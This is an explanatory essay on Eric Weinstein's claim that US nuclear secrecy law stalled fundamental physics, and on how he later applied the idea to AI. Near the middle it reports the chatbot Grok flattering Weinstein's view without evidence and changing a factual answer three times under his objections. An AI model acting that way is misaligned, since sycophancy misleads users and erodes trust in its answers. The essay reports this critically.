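# Eric Weinstein on nuclear secrecy, physics and AI

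## Who Weinstein is, and how US law made nuclear knowledge secret, 1940 to 1979

Eric Weinstein is an American mathematician and podcaster, known for hosting *The Portal* and for a long quarrel with academic physics. He holds a Harvard doctorate in mathematical physics and was formerly a managing director of Thiel Capital, the investment firm of the technology investor Peter Thiel. He has also proposed his own unified theory of physics, Geometric Unity, which he presented in 2013 and published as a draft in April 2021. He was then 55 and had never published a paper in a physics journal, according to Nonzero's *Is Eric Weinstein a crackpot?*

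Weinstein argues that after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, the US government came to regard fundamental physics (the search for the basic laws of matter, forces and spacetime) as too dangerous to conduct openly. He believes the Atomic Energy Act gives the government the legal means to restrict it, because the Act makes some knowledge secret as soon as someone writes it down. He suspects that the later stall in open research was deliberate. Since 2024 he has applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence.

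The argument relies heavily on history, and the standard account of that history is *Restricted Data* (2021) by the historian Alex Wellerstein. Wellerstein has never held a security clearance. In a review of the book for Inference (2021), the physicist Jeremy Bernstein quotes him as saying that this leaves gaps in the story but lets him publish what he found.

### The Reference Committee

American nuclear secrecy began among physicists, before the government had a policy on it. They learned in January 1939 that the uranium nucleus could split, and by spring a small group of foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard was asking colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the government released days after the bombing of Nagasaki, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France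 refused. Publication continued for about another year, although a few authors withheld papers.

In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals printed. He made the proposal to a division of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest. Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired it, and Breit ran the subcommittee on uranium fission. An editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually passed it round the subcommittee and then told the editor the outcome. Smyth called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. The committee soon had little to do, since war work absorbed most of the physicists who might have written such papers.

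In a telephone interview 35 years later, Breit remembered Frank Jewett, not Eisenhart, as chairman of the publications committee (Weart, 1975, *Gregory Breit*). He also recalled describing his subcommittee's subject as isotopes because he preferred not to mention uranium.

Weinstein alleges a larger deception, that the committee sent authors false rejections. In *Do breakthroughs require rule-breakers?*, a conversation with the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2026), he correctly called Breit's committee a "voluntary board". He then asked Eagleman to imagine a physicist outside the Manhattan Project who had independently worked out which elements mattered. Weinstein said this physicist might find that "the referees keep sending things back" as promising but incomplete. He named no actual author to whom this had happened.

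The evidence suggests instead that scientists were openly asked to delay publication. In 1946 the *Physical Review* printed a wartime letter on plutonium from Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley, with a notice, reproduced by Bernstein, that the letter "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". In 1945 Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation and hoped that the papers could appear after the war, so that their authors would get the credit. Neither statement makes much sense if the scientists thought that referees had found fault with their physics.

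An editor could still have put off an unknown outsider with a scientific pretext. Seaborg's group was close to the war effort, and Smyth describes the exchanges between Breit and the editors, not the letters that editors wrote to authors. But neither Smyth nor Breit mentions such a case, and one group of real outsiders knew why their book was late. After the war, some physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar and had no part in the bomb, wrote a book-length manuscript on the physics behind Smyth's history. They submitted it in 1946, and security concerns held it up until 1948. The son of one of them told readers of the Princeton Alumni Weekly that nobody censored the group, though someone persuaded them to drop one sensitive topic.

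### What the Atomic Energy Acts cover

After the war Congress put secrecy on a statutory footing. The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, handed the subject to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a new legal category, Restricted Data. The U.S. Congress (1954) then rewrote the statute, largely to let private companies into nuclear power, and kept the category with small changes. Since 1954 Restricted Data has meant all data concerning any of these subjects:

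- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons ("design" was new in 1954);
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain forms of uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition covers data regardless of who produced it or from what sources. Wellerstein thinks this breadth was deliberate. On the *About the blog* page of his website, Restricted Data, he points out that Congress wrote "all data" and did not limit the phrase to data that the government had created. Lawyers call the resulting doctrine "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase appears in the statute. Restricted Data is secret until an official acts to make it public. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, contrast this with ordinary classified information, which starts out open and becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

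The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to release any data that it judged publishable "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The 1954 Act contains a similar power, which the Department of Energy now holds. In the summer of 1957, Bernstein needed a clearance to sit in on a seminar at Los Alamos about controlled fusion, a possible source of civilian power. A little over a year later, the United States declassified the subject and presented its results in Geneva, alongside British and Soviet work.

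The Commission could also be heavy-handed with people who had followed the rules. In 1950 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. Bernstein, who knew Bethe, thought nobody was more careful with secrets, but the Commission had several thousand copies of the magazine and the printing plates destroyed. Keith Brueckner's case is closer to the born-secret doctrine itself. Brueckner was a theorist working on fusion as a source of electricity with KMS Industries, a private company unconnected to the Commission. When he applied for three patents in 1969, he learned that the government considered his work classified. He responded with a dozen more applications, and he and the government eventually compromised.

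This history partly supports Weinstein. In August 2025 he set out his reading of the law in a series of posts to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Portal Wiki's *Howard Morland* collects these posts. He complained that physicists who say secrecy covers only the parts of nuclear physics relevant to weapons have not read the Acts. He is correct about the text. Two of the three subjects on the list extend to civilian nuclear energy, and the definition goes by subject matter without mentioning academic fields.

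His own paraphrase, that nobody may write down an equation if it affects nuclear weapons "in any way", then goes too far in the other direction. In the posts, he applies that test to the Standard Model, the tested theory of the known particles and of all forces except gravity. Nuclear weapons depend on forces that the Standard Model describes, so he asked how anyone can know that the next change to its basic equations will not affect the weapons.

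Restricted Data includes data "concerning" the design of weapons. An equation that governs all matter, including the matter inside a weapon, is not about weapon design on any ordinary reading. If physical relevance were enough, textbooks on electromagnetism would be Restricted Data, and so would the Standard Model, which physicists have published and taught openly since the 1970s. Both Acts also declare a policy of encouraging the spread of scientific and technical information on atomic energy, which would be hard to reconcile with a definition that covered all of physics. A narrower version of Weinstein's worry remains. Someone who discovered a new law of physics and then worked out what it meant for weapons would plausibly have produced Restricted Data in the second step, and no appeal court has said where the first step ends.

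### Penalties and intent

The Act also does not make writing something down a crime in itself. The main offences are communicating Restricted Data, receiving it and tampering with it, and for a private citizen each requires a particular state of mind. The most serious communication offence requires intent to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation. A lesser one requires only "reason to believe" that the data will be used for one of those purposes. Current and former officials, contractors and licensees commit a separate, much less serious offence, punishable by a fine, if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person.

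Under these conditions, telling someone about a dream about nuclear weapons would be a crime only if the teller meant harm or had reason to expect it, even though the dream might well count as Restricted Data. A popular description of the law therefore somewhat overstates it. Howard Morland, the journalist at the centre of the 1979 case, once wrote that anyone who related such a dream was breaking the law, and Boing Boing's *The U.S. law that makes thinking a crime* (2025) repeats the line with approval.

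Weinstein has said that a breach can be a capital crime, which was true from 1946 to 1969. Under the 1946 and 1954 Acts, a court could impose death or life imprisonment for communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the country, but only if the jury recommended it. In January 1969 the Commission sent Congress a draft law to make life imprisonment the maximum for certain offences, in a letter now among the hearing papers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The U.S. Congress (1969) passed the change that December and applied it only to later offences. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, as amended up to July 2024, sets a maximum of life imprisonment and a $100,000 fine for the gravest form of the offence, and ten years and $50,000 for the "reason to believe" form.

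Part of the confusion may come from a different statute. The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a capital crime to deliberately hand defence material to enemy agents in wartime, as Galison explains in *Secrecy in Three Acts*. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were convicted under that law, not the Atomic Energy Act, and executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Espionage for a foreign power, which is very different from devising a new equation, can still carry the death penalty when it directly concerns nuclear weapons.

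The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate any of its provisions. This power matters more to publishers than the criminal penalties do. An order forbidding publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts ordinarily treat as the least tolerable limit on free speech.

### The Princeton paper and *The Progressive*

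Weinstein cites two episodes from the 1970s to show that secrecy in physics continued after the early Cold War. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate and by his own description a below-average physics student, wrote a junior paper that set out a design for an atomic bomb using only public information. He wanted to show that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could, and that the government therefore had to guard its plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson advised him. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute.

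Bernstein reports that Bethe called the design worthless, and that Dyson later said he had taken part only to show how easily anyone could get declassified material in Washington. In his exchange with Grok, Weinstein asked where he could find a copy of the paper today, which is a fair question about undergraduate coursework. The episode shows the born-secret doctrine reaching a student with no clearance and no access to secrets. But a paper on bomb design clearly falls under the first item in the statutory definition, so we can infer little from it about how the law would treat work on the basic laws of nature.

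In the second episode, Morland, who also had no security clearance, pieced together an article on the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print it in the spring of 1979 to show that nuclear secrecy protected very little. The government sued to stop publication. Its lawyers did not dispute that much of the material was already public, but they argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another."

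In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the magazine from publishing the article until a full trial. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised one here. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop nuclear weapons faster. He weighed the harm of wrongly silencing the magazine against the risk of nuclear war.

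Warren also dealt quickly with the intent requirement. As Zhang and Henderson read the ruling, once the government had shown that the information could do harm, he largely assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it would. If other courts did the same, the "reason to believe" clause would give private citizens little protection, at least against an injunction. This is probably the strongest support in this history for Weinstein's fears about the law.

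*The Progressive* appealed, and the appeal court heard argument in September 1979. Within days a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a long letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons. The letter contained much of the same information as the article. An injunction could no longer keep the material secret, and the government dropped the case the day after the letter appeared. The appeal court then dismissed the case as moot, without ruling on the injunction, because there was no longer a dispute to settle. The magazine published the article that autumn.

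The only ruling in favor of the born-secret doctrine is a trial judge's temporary order, which binds no other court. The case raised questions that were left open when the government dropped it, and Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* counts them among the central puzzles of American nuclear secrecy. Weinstein's description of the doctrine as "held back and never tested" is a little too strong, but it is closer to the truth than Grok's assurance to him that the courts had "upheld" it. He also takes from the government's defeat the lesson that suing made Morland's article famous, and he notes that string theory, which he regards as a harmless dead end, took over fundamental physics soon afterwards.

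## His claim that fundamental physics was slowed on purpose, and the case against it

Weinstein's theory of a deliberate slowdown grew out of an older complaint about university funding. In October 2021 he wrote that individual academics had lost their freedom because of the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that limited the research the military could pay for, and several later statutes. His followers collect such posts on The Portal Wiki's *Mansfield Amendment (1969)* page, and the ones from 2021 don't suggest a secret purpose. In November 2022, in a thread about whether the government had built fake UFOs, he wrote that "The moment the Mansfield amendment came in, physics began to stagnate." By June 2023 he was hinting at intent, writing that it was "AS IF we are deliberately trying to forget how to do actual physics."

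On 12 June 2025 he made the claim without the "as if". "We took whole areas of physics off line after the Manhattan project", he wrote, and he meant more than the nuclear physics of warheads. He offered this to explain the investor Marc Andreessen's account of a meeting at the Biden White House. He also predicted that the public would learn that research in fundamental physics had changed character twice, around 1970 and in 1983 and 1984.

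### The steps of the argument

The change around 1970 was in research funding. Since 1945 the Defense Department had paid for much open-ended university research. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, thought that the civilian National Science Foundation should fund general science instead. His amendment required military research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Congress softened the test a year later to a "potential relationship", but Weinstein thinks the damage lasted. According to Shortform's *The State of American Science, Breakthrough Coverups, and the Danger of Physics* (2026), he said on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026 that new funding structures and peer review began to constrain unconventional thinkers between 1965 and 1975, which he identified as the critical decade.

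The change in 1983 and 1984 was the rise of string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. It is the leading approach to quantum gravity, which describes gravity in terms of quantum theory. Weinstein connects its rise to John Aristotle Phillips's bomb paper and the *Progressive* case. In his view, the government learned from these that open suppression draws attention, and that it needed a quieter method, such as a theory that kept the best physicists busy and never connected to the physical world. "Quantum Gravity is known to be safe", he told the chatbot Grok in August 2025. "It doesn't create restricted data." He introduced this as "a truly crazy idea", and called it the only reason he could think of for physicists' loyalty to a theory that had failed for 40 years.

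He states the stall itself as fact but wavers on whether it was intentional. In November 2025, five months after his flat assertion in June, he wrote only that it "kinda looks like" the United States had "soft sunsetted real open research in fundamental physics". He then asked whether successful work continues in secret, perhaps as a second Manhattan Project on gravity, and answered, "I just don't know."

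He has been less careful about the 1950s. Two philanthropists, Roger Babson and Agnew Bahnson, funded gravity research in that decade, and in June 2025 Weinstein called them "obviously" fronts for national security. He cited an Australian intelligence document from about 1971, which is weak evidence of what the American patrons intended because it is foreign and was written some 15 years later.

### Could new physics affect a bomb?

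All this depends on a link between nuclear weapons and the rest of physics. The possible link Weinstein raised with Grok is that the next change to the Standard Model might affect weapons. He meant a change to its Lagrangian, the formula from which physicists derive the behaviour of the known particles.

Physicists can estimate the size of such an effect. Particles in a nuclear reaction typically have energies of around 10 MeV (million electronvolts). Suppose an undiscovered force has a carrier particle with a mass equivalent to 1 TeV, or a million MeV, roughly the range that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has been searching. At energy E, a carrier of mass M contributes to a reaction in proportion to 1/(E² − M²). When E is far below M, the size of this is close to 1/M². A massless carrier such as the photon, the carrier of electromagnetism, contributes 1/E². If the two forces are otherwise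 about equally strong, the ratio between them is

E²/M² = (10 MeV / 1,000,000 MeV)² = (10⁻⁵)² = 10⁻¹⁰.

The new force would therefore shift the reaction by about one part in ten billion, and nobody measures nuclear reaction rates nearly that precisely. This estimate doesn't apply to a light carrier, but such a particle would have to interact so weakly that decades of atomic and nuclear measurements had missed it. Weapon designers also work from measured reaction rates, which already include the effects of any undiscovered forces.

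Weinstein replies that a new force could do something different in kind, such as making stable matter decay. This argument is better than it may sound, because a tiny effect can be important if nothing else competes with it. The weak nuclear force also has heavy carriers, and by the same formula its effects at 10 MeV are only about 10⁻⁸. But it turns protons into neutrons and neutrons into protons, which no other known force can do, and the fusion that powers the Sun begins with such a change.

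Physicists have looked hard for the decay he describes. Super-Kamiokande, a huge underground water tank in Japan, has found no proton decaying in the way the simplest unified theories predict, and its data put the average lifetime for that decay above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. Ten kilograms of plutonium contain about 2.4 × 10²⁷ protons, so even if the lifetime were that short, one of them would decay about every ten million years.

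That limit applies to protons that decay on their own. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov in Moscow and Curtis Callan at Princeton worked out that a magnetic monopole, a heavy particle that unified theories predict but nobody has found, could trigger the decay of protons it met. Few, if any, results in particle theory seem to fit Weinstein's description of dangerous physics better. Both men published the result openly, within a few years of the *Progressive* case. In the same period the US Department of Energy, by then responsible for Restricted Data, paid for a detector in an Ohio salt mine to look for proton decay.

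The estimate also undermines the idea that string theory was the safe choice. String theorists expect quantum gravity to have effects at energies so high that the same ratio is about 10⁻⁴². But a rival theory with new particles at 1 TeV would also have a negligible effect on nuclear weapons, so a government worried about bombs had little reason to prefer string theory.

Grok gave Weinstein a different answer. Its reply began "Yes, you're spot on" and suggested that any adjustment to the Lagrangian "could subtly alter nuclear stability or yields", but did not estimate by how much. The exchange, which The Portal Wiki reproduces, is not evidence for his view, because he put most of his questions in the form "Am I wrong?" and chatbots tend to agree with their users. In October 2025 he asked Grok for the last year in which a theorist in their thirties held a Nobel Prize for fundamental physics,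 and it changed its answer from 1973 to 1957 to 1966 as he objected. Weinstein himself does not treat Grok as an authority when it disagrees with him. In January 2026 he told it "You are polluted by your corpus" when it described physics as a collegial field.

Weinstein's August 2025 thread began as a reply to a joke by Martin Bauer, a particle physicist. Bauer had written that it was "a real puzzle" why the government would classify nuclear results in the 1940s and 1950s, and that officials must have feared physics beyond the Standard Model "decades before it was formulated". The wiki dates Bauer's post to January 2023, which may be a mistake, since Weinstein answered it as if it were new. In reply, Weinstein cited the episodes of the 1970s and the breadth of the Atomic Energy Act, which can cover discoveries nobody has made yet. But Bauer's joke was about motive, and the bomb itself gave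 officials in 1950 an obvious one.

### What stalled, and when

Some people who dismiss Weinstein's theory agree that something went wrong in physics. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longtime critic of string theory, wrote of "a sort of intellectual collapse" in *Epistemic Collapse at the WSJ* (2025). In the comments below it, he called Weinstein's claims about UFOs and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "stupid irrelevant crap". Leonard Susskind of Stanford, one of string theory's founders, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the theory has limits but that progress has not slowed.

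In January 2026 a physicist who posts as nu_phases gave Weinstein a more detailed answer, which appears on The Portal Wiki's *The Only Game in Town (TOGIT)*. The physicist had once listed 31 breakthroughs from the previous 40 years, leaving out any that had won a Nobel Prize. This time he cited neutrino mass. The original Standard Model treats neutrinos as massless, but theorists predicted that they have mass, and experiments confirmed it. Weinstein replied that the idea dated from the 1960s and copied something already known about quarks. He accepted that cosmology, condensed matter and other fields had advanced, but said that the argument was about the Lagrangians of the Standard Model and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

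Physics advanced even by that narrow test. In 1998 Super-Kamiokande's results showed that neutrinos have mass, which requires new terms in the Standard Model. The same year two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which most physicists describe by adding a constant to Einstein's equations. One team worked from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which belongs to the Department of Energy. The laboratory now runs DESI, a survey that has found hints that dark energy, the name for whatever is causing this acceleration, changes over time. Weinstein cites those hints in support of his own theory. 4gravitons' *Congratulations to Francis Halzen!* (2026) reports that Halzen won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics for the work that led to IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole.

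Still, nobody has found a new force, or a particle that the theories of the 1970s had not predicted. Weinstein is right on this narrower point, and nu_phases conceded that a small group of theorists had taken too large a share of the resources and delivered less than it promised.

The Mansfield Amendment is a poor explanation. Physics kept advancing after it passed. In 1973 theorists at Princeton and Harvard worked out how the strong force weakens at short distances. One of them, David Gross, had been trying to prove that no theory of that type could describe the force. American laboratories found the charm quark in 1974 and, in 1975, the tau, a heavy relative of the electron that few had expected. The amendment also applied only to the Defense Department. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled nuclear secrets, paid for most of the country's big particle accelerators, and the largest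 of them reached full energy in 1972.

Research on gravity was more exposed because the military had been an important source of funding. According to the Portal Wiki, the Defense Department's spending on basic research fell by 25 to 30 percent in real terms by the mid-1970s, while the National Science Foundation's budget for such research doubled. The wiki argues that the Foundation's reviewers were more cautious than the military's programme managers, who could fund an unconventional researcher for decades on a hunch. That may well be true, but the Foundation also paid for LIGO, a huge and risky project that detected gravitational waves in 2015. Moving research from the military to a civilian agency whose grantees publish their results would also be a poor way to hide dangerous physics.

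String theory's rise in 1984 has a well-documented scientific cause. That year Michael Green in London and John Schwarz in California showed that one version of the theory avoids a mathematical inconsistency that had ruled out many others. Meanwhile, its main competitor was failing experimental tests. The simplest unified theory, SU(5), predicted that protons would decay often enough to be detected in the experiments of the early 1980s, but those experiments found no decays. Woit, in *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* (2026), describes such theories as long since ruled out by experiment. Gross explained the attraction of strings a few years later by saying "there is no other game in town". Other attempts at unification had failed, he said, "and this game hasn't failed yet."

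Weinstein thinks physicists drew the wrong lesson from SU(5) and should have kept the goal of unification while changing the mathematics. He has turned Gross's phrase into an accusation that string theorists both compete with their rivals and referee them. The philosopher Richard Dawid, in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, gives two ordinary reasons why string theory hasn't been tested. Its distinctive predictions are out of experimental reach, and the mathematics is so hard that nobody has come close to completing it. Dawid also argues that a theory becomes more credible when decades of searching turn up no viable alternative. That argument holds only if the search was fair, and Weinstein says it was not. In Shortform's *#2503*, a summary of his May 2026 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, he describes critics of string theory who struggled to publish and lost their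 chance of jobs.

If senior theorists shut out their rivals to protect their own status and grants, government action isn't needed to explain the slowdown. Weinstein often tells the story this way himself. In the January exchange he blamed Gross, Susskind and the string theorist Edward Witten by name for the lost decades and did not mention national security. IAI TV's *Eric Weinstein*, an interview on string theory, presents the remedy as a change in the field's culture.

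The stall was also international. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, is not subject to the Atomic Energy Act. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An American fashion for string theory could have spread to theorists in Europe and Asia, but CERN's detectors would record a new particle whatever the theorists preferred. The only new fundamental particle the collider has found so far is the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in 1964. The United States contributed $531 million to the collider's construction.

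Weinstein asks why Congress "really" cancelled an even larger American machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. By then its estimated cost had grown from about $4 billion to more than $11 billion. Cost is also part of the most likely explanation for the whole stall. The Standard Model has passed nearly every test that experimenters can afford, so theorists have had few surprises to work from, and each new collider costs more and may find nothing.

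### Where the secret work would be

On *All-In*, co-host David Friedberg objected that secrets leak. Weinstein answered with a newspaper story about Los Alamos. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a mysterious closed city in New Mexico under J. Robert Oppenheimer, yet the public didn't learn of the bomb until Hiroshima. So a leak can appear in print and make no difference. But Soviet spies were already inside the project, and the bomb had to stay secret for only another 17 months, whereas a programme dating from the 1980s would have had to stay secret for 40 years.

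Secret research also leaves gaps that outsiders can notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Weinstein looks for similar gaps, but he has not identified a group of leading theorists who vanished in the 1980s. In October 2022 he wrote of the people qualified for such work, "We can account for every relevant PhD." The next month he called the absence of top physicists from the UFO story "a huge red flag" that the supposed alien craft were fakes. By the same reasoning, a secret gravity programme is improbable if no physicists are missing.

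His leading candidate for a hidden home is Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund on Long Island. His interest in it is understandable. Its founder, James Simons, was a distinguished geometer whose mathematics physicists use, and a former code-breaker for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre. The firm has about 300 employees, 90 of them with doctorates in mathematics, physics or computer science, according to InvestmentNews.

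The ordinary account explains all of this. Fin24's *Meet the scientists who makes the world's most money* (2016) points out that code-breakers and traders both search for faint signals in noise. Simons recruited people he knew from code-breaking and from the mathematics department he had chaired at Stony Brook University. He had lost the code-breaking job after denouncing the Vietnam War in a letter to the *New York Times*, so he would be an unlikely choice to run a secret government laboratory. The trading is also real. The tax authorities fought the firm over it for years, and in 2021 its current and former executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion.

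In March 2024 Weinstein searched a Pentagon report on UFOs for the hedge fund Renaissance and some three dozen other names and terms. Most did not appear, and he advised scientists to "Follow the Silence". But the report would also have left out Renaissance if the fund had nothing to do with UFOs.

Physicists did face a real case of secrecy in the autumn of 2026, and the company OpenAI was responsible. Its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory, the type of theory that describes every force except gravity. OpenAI announced the result in October but gave the full 1,147-page write-up only to a small group of theorists, led by Gross. Woit and many others objected in public. Woit describes how outsiders began using AI to reconstruct the explanation within hours after the group released the computer-checked version of the proof.

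### Geometric Unity

Weinstein has a personal stake in the argument. If physicists turned away from real unification in 1984, by design or through arrogance, their cold reception of his own theory, Geometric Unity, is weak evidence against it. When Grok asked in the August 2025 thread which rival to string theory interested him most, he named Geometric Unity. Nonzero observes that the theory, if correct, could place him next to Einstein.

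Critics have given technical reasons for rejecting Weinstein's theory, Geometric Unity. Science 2.0's *Eric Weinstein's Geometric Unity Has a Fundamental Flaw* objects that it does not reduce the four forces to one, which particle physicists expect a unified theory to do. Timothy Nguyen, who has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT, and a co-author wrote a paper on what they regard as the theory's flaws. According to a commenter on Woit's blog, Weinstein declines to respond because the co-author uses a pseudonym.

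He has openly acknowledged his conflict of interest. In June 2023, he wrote, "I have a huge dog in this fight", and added that he struggled every day against his own wish to see Geometric Unity proved correct.

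## How he extended the claim to AI, 2024 to 2026

Weinstein's case for secrecy in AI began with a story told by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In May 2024 they went to Washington to raise concerns about AI policy and met senior Biden White House staff. That July, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) said the White House had told them the government could make parts of mathematics secret, as it had once done with physics.

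### The White House story

By their account, the investors had argued that AI is mathematics, so regulating the technology rather than its uses might ban some kinds of mathematics. Andreessen said he was quoting the official's reply "verbatim", and Fortune printed it the next day. The official supposedly said, "We classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", and that the research "vanished". The official supposedly added that the government could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he could not tolerate the idea of linear algebra, a standard undergraduate subject, becoming a state secret.

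He told the story again in December 2024, after Donald Trump had won the election, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss for The Free Press. This time he referred to the Cold War instead of the nuclear era, and said that entire branches of physics "went dark" and did not proceed. Research that "vanished," as he put it in July, might only have disappeared from public view, but research that did not proceed has stopped, which is much closer to what Weinstein believes happened. Because the wording changed, at most one of the two versions can be verbatim.

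Horowitz, who says he made the argument about mathematics himself, remembers a more modest reply. When the newsletter writer AWG (2026) asked him about it that February in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, he quoted the official as saying, "We did that in the '40s around nuclear physics", and adding that some of it was still classified.

That version is unsurprising, because the government did classify nuclear physics in the 1940s, and some weapons data from then are still secret. Even Andreessen's stronger wording has an ordinary explanation. Papers on fission disappeared from journals during the war, and research on controlled fusion stayed secret until 1958. An official who roughly knew this history could have said that both areas of physics went dark, although both later reopened.

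AWG's interview also shows how easily a story about nuclear physics can become one about fundamental physics in retelling. AWG already assumed in his question that the government had "purportedly classified" advances in fundamental physics. When editing Horowitz's answer, he added the word "fundamental" several times in square brackets. The addition fits what Horowitz went on to say, since he compared the age of Einstein with the slow progress afterwards and wondered whether the government had "put something away" that physicists now need. But Horowitz was speculating, not repeating what the official had told him, and he said twice that he did not know what the government had classified.

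### The investors and the officials

Neither man has publicly identified the official. TechCrunch (2024) said it was unclear whom Andreessen had met, or how the others present would recall the discussion. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a passage from the investors' July podcast in which they listed some of the people they had met, including Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. The passage doesn't connect any of them with the remark about physics. The investors have not named the fields either, and nobody has published a record of the conversation.

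Both investors had reasons to make the administration sound alarming. They recorded the podcast to explain why they were endorsing Trump. Their firm had backed AI startups, including Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, and had invested heavily in cryptocurrency, which they accused Biden's regulators of trying to crush. Andreessen described a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains as "the final straw". He gave at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump, according to The Free Press, which disclosed that he and his wife had been early investors in the publication. These interests make it more likely that Andreessen remembered, or chose to repeat, the most frightening version of the conversation, though they don't mean that the two men invented it.

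Techdirt goes further and argues that policy was a pretext and the investors wanted access to power. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models, and Techdirt could find no sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted their choice. Their apparent lack of regret raises doubts about how much they cared about the principle, but it is weak evidence of what an official said two years earlier.

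Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, came closest to giving an official reply. The journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him in March 2025 for a podcast episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, and played a clip of Andreessen describing the May 2024 meetings. In the clip, Andreessen says officials planned to confine AI to two or three large companies under direct government control, with no startups. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, and that Andreessen had talked about startups and competitiveness.

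Buchanan cited the administration's record as evidence against the threat, though he didn't flatly deny it. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a long section on competition, and the government's purchasing rules favoured a wide variety of suppliers. In July 2024, the same month as the investors' podcast, the administration published a report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict them. The White House (2024) had also said in January that it was committed to promoting competition, in its summary of a meeting on AI and competition policy.

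Buchanan did concede that the economics of ever larger models push the industry towards big companies, though he said the administration had tried to resist this. An official explaining that trend to a worried investor could easily have sounded as if they were announcing a plan. The remark about physics may also have been a misunderstanding, in which an official meant that the government had the power to classify research but left the impression that it intended to.

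But Klein didn't play the part of the story about physics, and Buchanan didn't bring it up. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, also disputed Andreessen's account. Altman had been in meetings with the administration and other companies, and said he had never heard anything like a plan to let only a few firms build AI. He had a stake in the question, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of those firms, and his denial doesn't cover classified physics either.

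The story spread again in March 2026, during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied "True" to the old clip in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). In 2024 Sacks was an investor and a Trump supporter, not a member of Biden's staff, so his endorsement adds little to what Andreessen had already said.

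### Weinstein's retelling

Weinstein began retelling the story within weeks of the first podcast. On 7 August 2024 he joined a discussion hosted by Nicole Shanahan, then Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s running mate. In his version, recorded in The Portal Wiki's *Council of the Canceled with Eric Weinstein, Jay Bhattacharya and Mike Benz*, the White House told the investors, "We had to do it for theoretical physics." Andreessen had said "areas of physics in the nuclear era". The word "theoretical" appears to be Weinstein's own, and it shifts the focus from the bomb towards the search for basic laws of physics.

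He then explained it by citing Restricted Data, which he said covers any idea that might "potentially impinge upon nuclear weaponry", even one that a person with no government job writes down at a café table. He also cited deemed exports, which he described as ideas that people can't share with foreign nationals. Both are real legal categories, which makes it more believable that an official would talk this way. But Restricted Data concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material, so it doesn't explain how the government would classify the mathematics of AI. Export rules come closer because they can apply to technical know-how in many fields.

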